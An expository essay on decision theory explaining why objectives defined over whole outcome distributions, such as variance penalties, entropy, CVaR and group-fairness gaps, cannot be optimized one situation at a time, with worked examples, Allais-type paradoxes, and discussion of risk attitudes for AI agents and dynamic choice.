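# Objectives defined over whole outcome distributions, and why they cannot be optimized one situation at a time

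## What it means for an objective to depend on the whole distribution

An objective is a rule that ranks courses of action, usually by giving each one a number. The most familiar is expected utility, which is the sum of every possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability. Each outcome's contribution to that sum depends only on its own score and probability, not on what else might have happened. Many objectives in practical use lack this property. An investor may dislike volatility, a regulator may look only at the worst one per cent of losses, an engineer may want a robot to visit every part of a building, and the law may require a bank to approve loans at equal rates in two groups. These objectives score the distribution of outcomes as a whole rather than each outcome separately. An agent that maximizes expected utility can choose the best action in each situation separately, but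 an agent with one of these other objectives generally cannot, because the best action in one situation depends on what happens in the others.

A *situation* is one input, state or body of information in which the agent makes a choice, such as a single loan application or a position on a game board. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an act, possibly at random, in every situation. Each policy produces an *outcome distribution*, which is the probability of each outcome, taken over all situations and all the chance events within them. *Per-situation optimization* means choosing the best act in each situation without considering what the agent does or what happens in the others.

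### Why expected utility splits into separate decisions

Suppose that situation s arises with probability p(s), that the policy π then picks act a with probability π(a | s), and that this act leads to outcome o with probability P(o | s, a). The outcome distribution μ is

μ(o) = Σₛ p(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) · P(o | s, a)

and expected utility is Σₒ μ(o) · u(o), where u(o) is the score of outcome o. Substituting the first expression into the second and changing the order of the sums gives

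EU(π) = Σₛ p(s) · [ Σₐ π(a | s) · Σₒ P(o | s, a) · u(o) ]

The term in square brackets is the expected utility of the agent's behaviour in situation s, and it does not depend on any other situation. Since p(s) is never negative, raising one bracketed term can never lower the total, so maximizing each term separately maximizes the total.

The argument has two conditions. First, the agent must be free to choose separately in each situation. A budget shared between situations would make the choices depend on each other, even under expected utility. Second, the policy must not affect the probabilities p(s). If earlier acts influence which situations come later, a version of the argument still works using dynamic programming, which finds the best act at the last choice, replaces that choice with its value, and repeats this for each earlier choice.

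The decomposition rests on the *independence axiom*, a condition on preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* (Machina, 1985) states the axiom this way: lottery A is at least as good as lottery B if and only if getting A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as getting B with probability p and C otherwise, for every positive probability p and every third lottery C. Suppose A and B are the results of two acts in one situation, and C is everything that happens in all the other situations. The axiom then requires that C make no difference to the choice between the acts.

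A lottery can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities. If an objective V is linear in those probabilities, then V(pA + (1 − p)C) = pV(A) + (1 − p)V(C). When this mixture is compared with pB + (1 − p)C, the term (1 − p)V(C) appears on both sides and cancels, so a linear objective satisfies the independence axiom. Conversely, the two mixtures differ by p(A − B), which is the step from B to A, shortened and moved to another part of the space. Under the axiom, that step is an improvement everywhere or nowhere, so surfaces of equally good lotteries must be flat and parallel, like the level surfaces of a linear function. Machina draws the case of three payoffs as a triangle, in which an expected-utility maximizer's indifference curves are parallel straight lines.

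John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the full result in 1944. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent's preferences can be represented by an expected utility function exactly when they satisfy independence and three other axioms: the agent can compare any two lotteries, the comparisons are transitive, and small enough changes in probability do not cause jumps in preference. Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle* of 1954 plays the role of independence when the probabilities are not given. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event fails to occur, the preference between them should not depend on what that shared outcome is.

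A *distribution-level objective* does not meet this requirement. It is not linear in the outcome distribution, so it is not an average of scores given to single outcomes.

### Two small examples

An agent faces one of two equally likely situations. In Situation 1, the payoff is always 10. In Situation 2, the agent chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 10 and a guaranteed payoff of 13. Its objective is the mean payoff minus the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

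If the agent picks 10, the payoffs are (10, 10), with mean 10, variance 0 and a score of 10. If it picks 13, the payoffs are (10, 13). The mean is 11.5, each payoff is 1.5 away from it, the variance is 2.25 and the score is 11.5 − 2.25 = 9.25. So the agent picks 10, even though picking 13 would raise the second payoff by 3 units without lowering the first.

If Situation 1 instead yields 13, picking 10 in Situation 2 gives (13, 10), which again scores 9.25, and picking 13 gives (13, 13), which scores 13. The agent therefore picks 13. Its choice in Situation 2 has reversed, even though the options there and their odds are the same.

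The algebra shows where the tie comes from. For payoffs x₁ and x₂ the score is

(x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

and the square, once expanded, contains the product x₁x₂. No rearrangement turns that product into one term for Situation 1 plus another for Situation 2. The size of the bonus matters too. With Situation 1 back at 10, an extra d in Situation 2 adds d/2 to the mean and d²/4 to the variance, so the agent accepts an extra 1, is indifferent to an extra 2 and refuses an extra 3.

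Refusing the 3 is odd, since (10, 13) is at least as good as (10, 10) in both situations. This defect is well known in finance. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, observe that mean-variance preferences "fail to be monotone" in places, and they construct the closest substitute that never penalizes a larger payoff. The defect comes from the variance, and other distribution-level objectives don't have it, but in all of them one choice still depends on another.

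Single outcomes can be scored in this example, but the scores are valid only near a given policy. Machina shows that, for small changes, any smooth objective behaves like expected utility with a "local utility function" that varies from one distribution to the next. For mean minus variance, near a distribution with mean m, that function is x − (x − m)², up to a constant. Near (10, 10), a payoff of 10 scores 10 and a payoff of 13 scores 4. Near (13, 13), a payoff of 13 scores 13 and a payoff of 10 scores 1. Local scores can also be misleading about large changes. At (10, 13), where m is 11.5, a payoff of 13 scores 10.75 and a payoff of 10 scores 7.75, so shifting a little probability towards 10 in Situation 2 lowers the objective, but switching completely raises it from 9.25 to 10.

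When the objective is entropy, the best output for each input depends on the outputs for the others. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its outcomes. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and, for two outcomes, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are equally likely. Suppose an agent receives one of two equally likely inputs and answers each with output A or output B, and its objective is the entropy of its overall output distribution. The agent scores 0 if it gives the same output for both inputs and 1 bit if it gives different outputs.

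The best output for input 1 is B if the agent answers A to input 2, and A if it answers B. The best output for input 2 depends on the answer to input 1 in the same way, so neither input has a best output on its own. Randomizing does not produce a unique answer either. If the agent outputs A with probability q₁ on input 1 and q₂ on input 2, the overall share of A is (q₁ + q₂)/2, and every pair with q₁ + q₂ = 1 is optimal. One such pair is a fair coin on both inputs, which has the practical advantage that the agent can follow the same rule for both.

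This problem also arises on a larger scale in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with earlier steps counting for more. Expected reward is linear in this measure because it is the sum of each share multiplied by its reward. Exploration is a standard exception. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should visit all states as evenly as possible, which means maximizing the entropy of the occupancy measure. No fixed reward for entering a state captures this goal, because each additional visit to a state is worth less than the one before. Milosevic and Scherf write that with such objectives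 "dynamic programming no longer applies".

### A short catalogue

In the table, X is the payoff, E[X] its mean, and μ(o) the overall probability of outcome o.

| Objective | Formula | How the other situations enter |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σₒ μ(o) · log μ(o) | An outcome adds more when it is rare elsewhere |
| Mean minus variance | E[X] − λ · (E[X²] − (E[X])²), with λ > 0 | A payoff costs more the further it lies from the overall mean |
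| Quantile at level τ | q(τ) = the smallest x such that X ≤ x has probability at least τ | The other payoffs fix how many cases must clear a threshold here |
| CVaR at level α | (1/α) · ∫ q(t) dt, for t from 0 to α | A payoff counts only if it falls in the worst fraction α of all cases |
| Equal rates between groups | −abs(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the approval rates of two groups | Approving one applicant narrows or widens the gap according to the decisions on everyone else |

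Work on risk in reinforcement learning uses much the same criteria. *R2L* (2025) presents the variance, entropic and quantile criteria together, and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) describes conditional value at risk (CVaR) as especially popular because it gives fine control over the worst outcomes.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With ten equally likely situations and α = 0.2, it is the average of the two lowest payoffs. Suppose one situation pays 5 and the agent could raise that to 8. If two of the others pay 1 and 2 and the rest pay 20, CVaR is 1.5 with or without the improvement. If one of the others pays 1 and the rest pay 20, the improvement raises CVaR from 3 to 4.5. An agent that sees only the situation paying 5 cannot tell which case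 it is in, so it cannot tell whether the improvement would raise CVaR. The plan that is best under CVaR can also change once some of the uncertainty is resolved.

### Chance, situations and people

The formulas in the table leave open what the distribution ranges over. It can range over *chance* within one situation, as when an act leads to a gamble, over *situations*, as in the two examples above, or over *people*, with population shares in place of probabilities.

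For per-situation optimization it matters a great deal whether the spread lies within situations or between them. A standard identity splits the variance accordingly:

Var(X) = E[ Var(X | s) ] + Var( E[X | s] )

The total spread is the average spread inside situations plus the spread between the situations' averages. The first part is an average over s, so an agent that penalizes only that part can still treat each situation separately. In the money example, both options in Situation 2 are certain and so have no spread inside the situation, and such an agent would take the 13. Similarly, if an entropy objective is the average, over inputs, of the entropy of the output *given* the input, a fair coin is the best answer to each input taken alone. The policy that answers A to one input and B to the other then scores 0 bits, instead of the 1 bit it scored when the objective was the entropy of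 the output overall. What counts as chance inside a situation can also change, because each result of a gamble becomes a situation if the agent learns the result and still has a choice to make.

A separate issue arises when an outcome affects more than one person. Suppose a coin toss decides how two people fare. In the first scheme, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0. In the second, both get 10 or both get 0. Each person faces the same gamble in both schemes, so averaging over people and chance cannot distinguish them. The first scheme always produces a total of 10, but the two people end up unequal. The second always leaves them equal, but the total is either 0 or 20. A variance penalty favours the first scheme if it applies to the total and the second if it applies to the differences between people.

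A theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is relevant to this case if each person has a separate reward function. It shows that a single reward can rank all policies the same way as a rule for trading off several rewards only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. Maximizing the lowest expected reward cannot be reduced to a single reward, unless the same reward is always the lowest.

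### A curved utility function is something else

An objective can be risk-averse without being distribution-level. Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility, and the utility of a payoff is its square root, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. This agent prefers a sure 10 to an even chance of 0 or 20. In the money example, it still takes the 13 whatever Situation 1 pays, because the choice depends only on whether √13 is greater than √10.

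The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, but for different reasons. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but would need a very valuable upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. A curved utility function describes the first drinker well. The second cares about the spread of possible outcomes itself, and expected utility can represent that preference, if at all, only by falsely assuming that this person gets less from the second cup than from the first.

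Some patterns of choice fit no utility function whatever. The best known is from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
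| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. In each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so it cancels when we compare their expected utilities. Preferring L2 to L1 then requires 0.34 · u(2400) > 0.01 · u(0) + 0.33 · u(2500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse inequality. If we treat each block of tickets as a situation, the choice about tickets 1 to 34 depends on what tickets 35 to 100 pay, as in the money example.

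The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows such preferences. It starts with the worst payoff and adds each step up to the next payoff, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much and r is a function running from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. With r(p) = p^1.2 and dollars as utility, L1 scores about 2,398 and L2 scores 2,400, while L3 scores about 661 and L4 about 658. The rule therefore ranks L2 above L1 and L3 above L4, which is the popular pattern. It also ranks (10, 13), at about 11.3, above (10, 10), at 10, so an objective defined over the whole distribution need not share the defect of the variance.

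An objective can also be nonlinear in the probabilities and still rank lotteries as expected utility does. The *entropic risk measure*, −(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θX)] with θ > 0, is nonlinear because it takes the logarithm of an average. But it is an increasing function of E[−exp(−θX)], so it ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does with the exponential utility function −exp(−θx). The same equivalence holds for any objective that some order-preserving transformation makes linear in the probabilities.

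With curved utility, the best choice can still depend on rewards collected earlier. Skalse and Abate study an agent that collects rewards step by step and applies a concave function to the total, which is ordinary expected utility over complete histories. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, a reward depending only on the current state and act can represent this objective across all histories only if the function does no more than rescale the total or add a constant to it. For example, suppose an agent with square-root utility must choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. With no earlier winnings, it takes the 5, since √5 ≈ 2.24 beats ½√11 ≈ 1.66. With 100 already in hand, it takes the gamble, by about 10.268 to 10.247. If the running total is counted as part of the situation, the agent can again optimize each situation separately. Under mean minus variance,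 a record of the agent's own past would not be enough, because the best choice also depends on situations that did not come about.

### Plans and later choices

Those unrealized situations matter most when the agent chooses after learning which situation it is in. In the case where Situation 1 yields 10, the best advance plan under mean minus variance is to take 10 rather than 13 in Situation 2. But if the agent learns it is in Situation 2 and applies the same objective only to what can still happen, it prefers 13, because both options are now certain and have zero variance. Its preference has changed even though it has learned only which of the two foreseen situations occurred.

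Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of agent by how they deal with such changes. A *naive* chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and ignores that it may prefer something else later, so it plans to take 10 and then takes 13. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed when deciding now, so it expects to end up with (10, 13) and would rather have the offer of 13 withdrawn in advance. A *resolute* chooser carries out the original plan and takes 10 in Situation 2, even though it would prefer 13 if it considered only the outcomes still possible there.

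## The case for scoring each outcome separately

The agent that planned to take 10 and then wants 13 changes its mind because its objective ranks plans by their spread as well as their payoffs. Defenders of expected utility reply that the agent has left something out of its descriptions of the outcomes. If it cares about some aspect of the spread, such as regret or the fairness of a lottery, the description of each outcome should include that, and each fully described outcome can then have its own score. These defenders also argue that anyone choosing among complete plans should satisfy the independence axiom, and that over many gambles the average matters more than the spread. None of these arguments relies on money pumps or on Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem about choices made in stages.

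### Writing the concern into the outcome

The reply relies on the definition of an outcome in *Why you must maximize expected utility* (Fallenstein, 2012), a post on the forum LessWrong. An outcome is all the information about the world, past, present and future, that matters to the agent's final values. The agent must be indifferent between two courses of action that always lead to the same outcome, and also between two that give the same probability distribution over outcomes.

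A common objection to the independence axiom involves a parent with two children and one old car to give away. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than pick, whereas the axiom implies that a toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. The economist Peter Diamond used the same structure against John Harsanyi's utilitarianism. Fallenstein asks whether the parent would be just as happy to let the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher say which of them had behaved better, if either answer seemed equally likely. A parent who would object to this wants a certain kind of procedure, not just a probability of one half for each child, since the teacher's answer would provide that too. Whether anyone tossed a coin is a fact about the world, so "the younger child got the car after a toss" and "the younger child got the car because I chose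 her" are different outcomes with different utilities, and the preference no longer conflicts with the axiom.

The Allais choices can be handled the same way. L2 is a sure $2,400, while L1 carries a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If utility equals dollars, L1 is worth 2,409 and L2 2,400, while L3 is worth 825 and L4 816, so someone who cares only about money takes L1 and L3. Now suppose that winning nothing in L1, after a 99 per cent chance of winning, is so disappointing that it feels like losing a further d dollars. L1 is then worth 2,409 − 0.01 · d, which is less than L2 if d is more than 900. In L3 two thirds of the tickets pay nothing, so losing is not very disappointing and L3 is still worth more than L4. With this change, the popular choices, L2 and L3, maximize expected utility.

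The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this reply in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay that rejects the axiom. The essayist objects that the reply empties the axiom of content, because no behavior could violate it if an outcome can include any feeling or any feature of the context. The Allais choosers do violate the axiom if outcomes are the things economists and financial advisers usually count, such as money or years of life.

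A particular re-description can still be wrong. To remove the disappointment, one reader of the essay suggested offering the same gambles with the prize going to a charity and the chooser never learning the result. Nobody in the discussion knew of such a study. One commenter reported that, for a charity, they would still choose the certain million in the first pair and the long shot in the second, but would take the riskier gamble in both pairs if a friend stood to win ten dollars. That is one person's introspection, but it suggests that disappointment may not be the whole explanation.

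Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, answers the charge of triviality by separating what a person prefers from whether those preferences fit some utility function. Someone who pays to swap an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for an apple could claim to like different fruits at different times. The claim fits the trades, but it is probably false. Once we know the preferences, the theory does constrain them, since no utility function can rank puppies above flowers, flowers above mud and mud above puppies. By this standard, the defence of the Allais choices depends on whether people really would feel more than $900 worth of disappointment.

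Fallenstein also limits what an outcome may include. In her example, a manager, Alice, gives Bob a larger bonus because she could have recommended him for a project he would have loved and decided not to. Alice may care about this, but only as a fact about the world that any agent could care about, such as that the company held Bob back. To explain why, Fallenstein imagines two AIs with identical preferences and beliefs, one in control of the stock markets and the other of the world's nuclear weapons. If their preferences depended on what each of them personally could have done, they would have a conflict of interest despite their identical programming. An outcome may include regret, because it is a feeling that somebody has, and it may include a coin toss, but not a bare probability. If a child had a 50 per cent chance of the car, Fallenstein counts what people did and believed about that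 chance as properties of the world, but not the chance itself.

Re-describing outcomes can also produce an ordinary utility without letting the agent choose separately in each situation. For mean minus variance, Machina's local score x − (x − m)² becomes an ordinary utility if each outcome includes the mean m of its distribution as well as the payoff x. The average of these scores is exactly the mean minus the variance. But taking 13 instead of 10 in Situation 2 raises m, which also changes the outcome in Situation 1, so the agent still has to consider both at once. The parent's coin toss avoids this problem because everything that matters about it happens within one situation. In the Allais case, disappointment depends on what the other tickets pay. This causes no problem while those payoffs are fixed, but if the chooser could set them too, the choices would again depend on each other.

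### Choosing among complete plans

An agent with unlimited computing power could make a single choice among policies, where a policy is a lookup table that lists what to do in every possible situation. Fallenstein's ideal of rationality is an agent that chooses this way.

Her argument for independence starts with a bet. Omega, a powerful being, will toss a fair coin and invites bets by post. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3 per cent chance that Omega has left, in which case it cancels the game and will probably send a book worth $55 to $70, whatever the bet was. Heads is the better bet if Omega is still around, and the choice makes no difference if it has left, so heads is right and we don't need to know the book's value. This reasoning relies on dominance, the idea that an option is better if it is better in some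 cases and no worse in any. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) shows that Savage's separability axiom is equivalent to a dominance condition.

Fallenstein then compares independence with a rule about evidence. The two possible results of an experiment cannot both make a hypothesis more likely, because its current probability is already the average of its probabilities after each result, weighted by the chance of that result. Likewise, if one result would make a plan more attractive to an agent and the other would make it no less attractive, the agent should already find the plan more attractive.

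Mean minus variance violates this rule. When Situation 1 pays 10, the agent is indifferent between the plans after learning that Situation 1 has occurred, and prefers taking 13 after learning that Situation 2 has occurred. Yet beforehand the agent prefers the plan that takes 10. The Allais pattern also violates the rule if outcomes are just sums of money. Under the rule, someone who prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500 should choose L2 and L4, and someone with the opposite preference should choose L1 and L3.

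The comparison is weaker than it looks. It is a matter of arithmetic that a present probability is an average of later ones, but whether the value of a plan is an average of later values is exactly what the two sides disagree about. The textbook chapter *Risk* has a derivation in which this assumption is easy to see. It begins with an axiom from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey,

U(O₁ or O₂) = U(O₁) · Cr(O₁ | O₁ or O₂) + U(O₂) · Cr(O₂ | O₁ or O₂)

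where Cr is the agent's degree of belief and the two outcomes cannot both occur, which a detailed enough description always ensures. Choosing an act with these two possible outcomes amounts to choosing "O₁ or O₂". If the act does not affect which state of the world obtains, its utility therefore equals its expected utility. But the axiom already values an uncertain prospect by averaging, and someone who cares about spread would reject it.

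Choosing among complete plans does not by itself lead to independence either, since an agent could rank lookup tables by the entropy of their outputs. Fallenstein rules this out, arguing that a probability distribution is not something to steer the world towards and that anyone tempted to do so should suspect that "something has gone terribly wrong". This is plausible for a single coin toss, but less so for a robot that should visit every part of a building or a bank that should lend evenly, because their distributions consist of real visits and real loans. Fallenstein's definition can accommodate these aims by treating the complete record of visits or loans as one outcome and applying expected utility to whole records. But a record's score need not be a sum of separate scores for each visit, so the robot still cannot choose a room without considering the other visits.

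### One gamble and a hundred

Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, drops the independence axiom and derives most of expected utility from the number of gambles an agent expects to face. He assumes a utility scale and replaces the axiom with two conditions. First, the agent never prefers a gamble to a guaranteed payment of the gamble's mean. Second, the agent values a gamble almost as much as its mean if the gamble's spread is small enough relative to that mean. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the agent prefers any gamble with mean μ and standard deviation below δμ to a guaranteed (1 − ε)μ.

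Suppose the agent can accept or refuse n independent gambles, each with mean β > 0 and a standard deviation below K. If it accepts them all, the total has mean nβ. Variances of independent gambles add, so the total's standard deviation is below K√n. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is therefore below K/(β√n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With enough gambles, the agent must prefer the total to a guaranteed (1 − ε)nβ. If it refused a fraction ε or more of the gambles, the mean of the rest would be at most (1 − ε)nβ, and it would like them no better than that guaranteed payment. So it must accept more than a fraction 1 − ε of them, and Armstrong concludes that aggregation makes the agent act almost like an expected-utility maximizer.

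In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to Accident 1, where it will certainly save one person, or to Accident 2, where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The table compares one such choice with 100 independent copies, all decided the same way.

| Measure of lives saved | Accident 1, once | Accident 2, once | Accident 1, 100 times | Accident 2, 100 times |
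|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.5 | 100 | 150 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 15 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1 | 0 | 100 | 135 |
| CVaR at the 5 per cent level | 1 | 0 | 100 | about 119 |
| Mean minus variance | 1 | −0.75 | 100 | −75 |

An agent that subtracts the standard deviation, or that looks only at the worst 5 per cent of cases, prefers Accident 1 for a single rescue and Accident 2 for a hundred. Always choosing Accident 2 saves fewer than 100 people only if at most 33 of the 100 attempts succeed. The chance of that is about 0.04 per cent, well below Thoma's limit of 0.5 per cent.

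Mean minus variance ranks Accident 1 higher in both cases. Its penalty grows as fast as the mean, so the penalty still matters however many times the choice is repeated. This objective fails Armstrong's condition on narrow gambles once the totals are large, so his theorem does not cover it.

The theorem also requires the gambles to be independent. If a single unknown fact decided all 100 rescues, choosing Accident 2 every time would save either 300 people or nobody, and the standard deviation would be 150, as large as the mean. Carlsmith imagines a choice between saving one person for certain and a 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand, where the chance depends on some unknown digits of pi. Someone could choose the second option repeatedly and never save anyone. He also observes that the long-run argument does not apply to a choice a person makes only once, and that choosing a career comes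 close to this. He still favours expected utility, but because of the theorems that derive it from axioms.

Armstrong accepts a similar limit in a follow-up post, *In conclusion* (2009). He recommends expected utility for nearly all decisions, but for rare and extreme ones, such as those about the risk that a rogue AI poses to humanity, he prefers a rule that penalizes very large standard deviations. Adding more cases also reduces only the spread that comes from chance. If a bank approves 60 per cent of one group's applications and 40 per cent of another's, the gap stays at 20 points however many applications it receives.

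### A user's single choice and a developer's many

The same decision can be a single gamble for one person and part of a large total for another. Thoma argues that this matters for AI agents such as self-driving cars, which make decisions on behalf of people. Designers usually write an objective function that measures how well the agent has achieved its goals, then program or train the agent to maximize the function's expected value. Such an agent is neutral about risk to the goals themselves. If the function counts lives equally, the agent must choose even a 34 per cent chance of saving three people over saving one person for certain, because the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in a person who would save the one instead.

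She notes that economists often use "utility" for whatever numbers represent a person's preferences. In that sense, a curved utility function can express caution even when all lives count equally. The designers' approach rules this out because it treats utility as a direct measure of success.

In another of Thoma's cases, a car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person, and changing lanes carries a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. She suggests that many drivers would stay in lane to rule out two deaths, although the expected number of deaths is 0.003 if they stay and 0.002 if they change lanes. The manufacturer in effect decides many such cases at once. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane leads to 300 expected deaths and changing lanes to 200, and the chance that changing lanes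 causes more than 250 deaths is only about 0.7 per cent.

Thoma concludes that an agent acting for its user should sometimes be risk-averse, while one acting for its developer or a regulator should be risk-neutral in each case. Cautious cars would almost certainly kill more people overall, but risk-neutral cars would make choices that their owners reject even after reflection. The owners would have no reason to accept risk-neutral cars for the sake of coordination, because one car's choice does not affect the results of another's.

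Thoma's case for risk neutrality is strongest where the errors of different cars are independent. Cars that run the same software may misjudge the same kind of scene in the same way, which would make the developer's total less predictable than her figures suggest.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, makes a similar distinction between AI agents that act as proxies, copying their user's attitude to risk, and off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. Its evidence that users are cautious includes a 2002 study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, who offered people ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Depending on the condition, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse and 13 to 29 per cent were risk-neutral. A curved utility function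 for money would also produce these results, so they are evidence against risk neutrality but not against expected utility.

The right design depends partly on why people avoid risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose adviser secretly gambles the client's retirement savings and wins. If caution is only a way of getting money, the client has lost nothing. If the client minds the gamble itself, something has gone wrong even though it paid off, and they think the best way to represent this is to include the gamble in the client's utilities. This is re-description again, and it favours a proxy. To support the view that caution is only a way of getting money, they point to retirement savings, where caution about each investment is costly over time. They reproduce a broker's illustration in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio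 and $892,028 in an aggressive one. At worst, the aggressive portfolio loses 44.4 per cent of its value and the conservative one loses 14.0 per cent.

### When gains compound

*On The Independence Axiom* objects that Armstrong's theorem is about gambles that add up, whereas investment returns multiply. Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any fraction of current wealth, at even odds, on a coin that lands in the bettor's favour 60 per cent of the time. Staking everything each time maximizes expected wealth, which grows by 20 per cent a round and after 100 rounds is about 83 million times the starting amount. But a single loss bankrupts the bettor, so that average comes entirely from the chance of winning 100 times in a row, which is less than 1 in 10²².

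What a single bettor experiences over a long run is the growth rate

g(f) = 0.6 · log(1 + f) + 0.4 · log(1 − f)

which is the expected logarithm of the factor by which one bet multiplies wealth. It is highest at f = 0.2. Choosing the stake that maximizes this rate is known as the Kelly rule. With 60 wins in 100 rounds, a bettor who always stakes 20 per cent ends up with about 7.5 times the starting wealth. One who always stakes half ends up with about 3 per cent of it, even though every bet was favourable.

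A commenter on the essay makes the expected-utility reply that the Kelly bettor has logarithmic utility. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so log wealth does add up from one bet to the next, and Armstrong's argument can use it as the utility scale. The bettor can also treat each bet separately, because the best fraction to stake is the same at every level of wealth.

The essay rejects this reading. Ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, uses the logarithm of wealth only when wealth compounds. When gains add up, it uses money itself. Consider an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $50. Under this approach, the bet is worth taking at any level of wealth in an additive setting, because the average gain is $5. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept it with $10,000 but refuse it with $100. The essay argues that replacing an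 additive process shared by two gambles with a compounding one can therefore reverse the preference between them, which would violate independence.

The commenter answers that the two approaches agree when bets are small compared with wealth, but that when bets are large, ignoring risk can ruin the bettor and defeat the aim of long-run growth. Another reader doubts that the approach can compare additive and compounding gambles, because no single scale suits both. If so, it violates the axiom that any two lotteries must be comparable. The author concedes that the axiom would hold if the type of process counted as part of the outcome, but considers that a trivial fix. Compounding is thus a good reason not to maximize expected money. In the cases that made the Kelly rule attractive, maximizing expected logarithmic utility leads to the same choices.

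The growth-maximizing bettor does not need to be a resolute chooser, though the essay also presents it as one. If the bettor reconsiders after every round and looks only at what can still happen, it will choose to stake 20 per cent again. Unlike the agent that maximizes mean minus variance, it never has to keep to a plan it no longer prefers.

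## The case for choosing a whole policy and keeping to it

Unlike a bettor who maximizes long-run growth, an agent that maximizes mean minus variance can have a reason to abandon its plan. The agent planned to take 10 in Situation 2, but once there it prefers 13. Some economists and philosophers think changing its mind would be a mistake. In their view, an agent should choose the best whole policy and follow it, even in situations where another act looks better on its own.

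### Risks that did not come true

The agent changes its mind because, on reaching Situation 2, it drops Situation 1 from the calculation. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that an agent whose objective is not linear in the probabilities has no reason to do this. The risk of landing in Situation 1 is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", because the agent has already lived through it, but that does not make it irrelevant.

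An agent that follows Machina keeps the full distribution in its calculation. In Situation 2 it compares (10, 10) with (10, 13), where the first number is what it would have received in Situation 1. These score 10 and 9.25, just as they did beforehand, so it takes the 10. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, expresses the idea as a conditional preference function. If the agent has already faced a probability q of outcome x, it values a remaining prospect Z at

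V(Z | x, q) = V(x with probability q, Z with probability 1 − q)

where V is the original objective. The plan that was best at the start stays best, because the agent is still applying the same function to the same distributions.

An example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, retold by Lotito, illustrates the disagreement. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and someone will draw one at 9:00. If it is orange, the player wins a prize Q. If it is white, the player chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The player announces at 8:55 what they would choose if the ball were white, then makes the actual choice at 9:05 if it was. Should the choice at 9:05 depend on what Q was? Should the announcement differ from the choice?

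Anyone who answers no to both questions must make the same announcement whatever Q is, as the independence axiom requires. But people with the usual Allais preferences announce the certain million if Q is $1 million and the gamble if Q is nothing. Machina's agent answers yes to the first question and no to the second. By 9:05 an orange ball is no longer possible, but a player who has just missed an 89 per cent chance of a million has borne a different risk from one who has just escaped an 89 per cent chance of nothing.

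*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) starts from the same idea but draws a narrower conclusion. If a past risk matters because it brought a loss or a gain, it should matter only when it changed the agent's options. If the lottery that was best at the start is still available, and every current alternative was also available at the start, the agent has nothing to be disappointed or elated about, and choosing that lottery should still be optimal.

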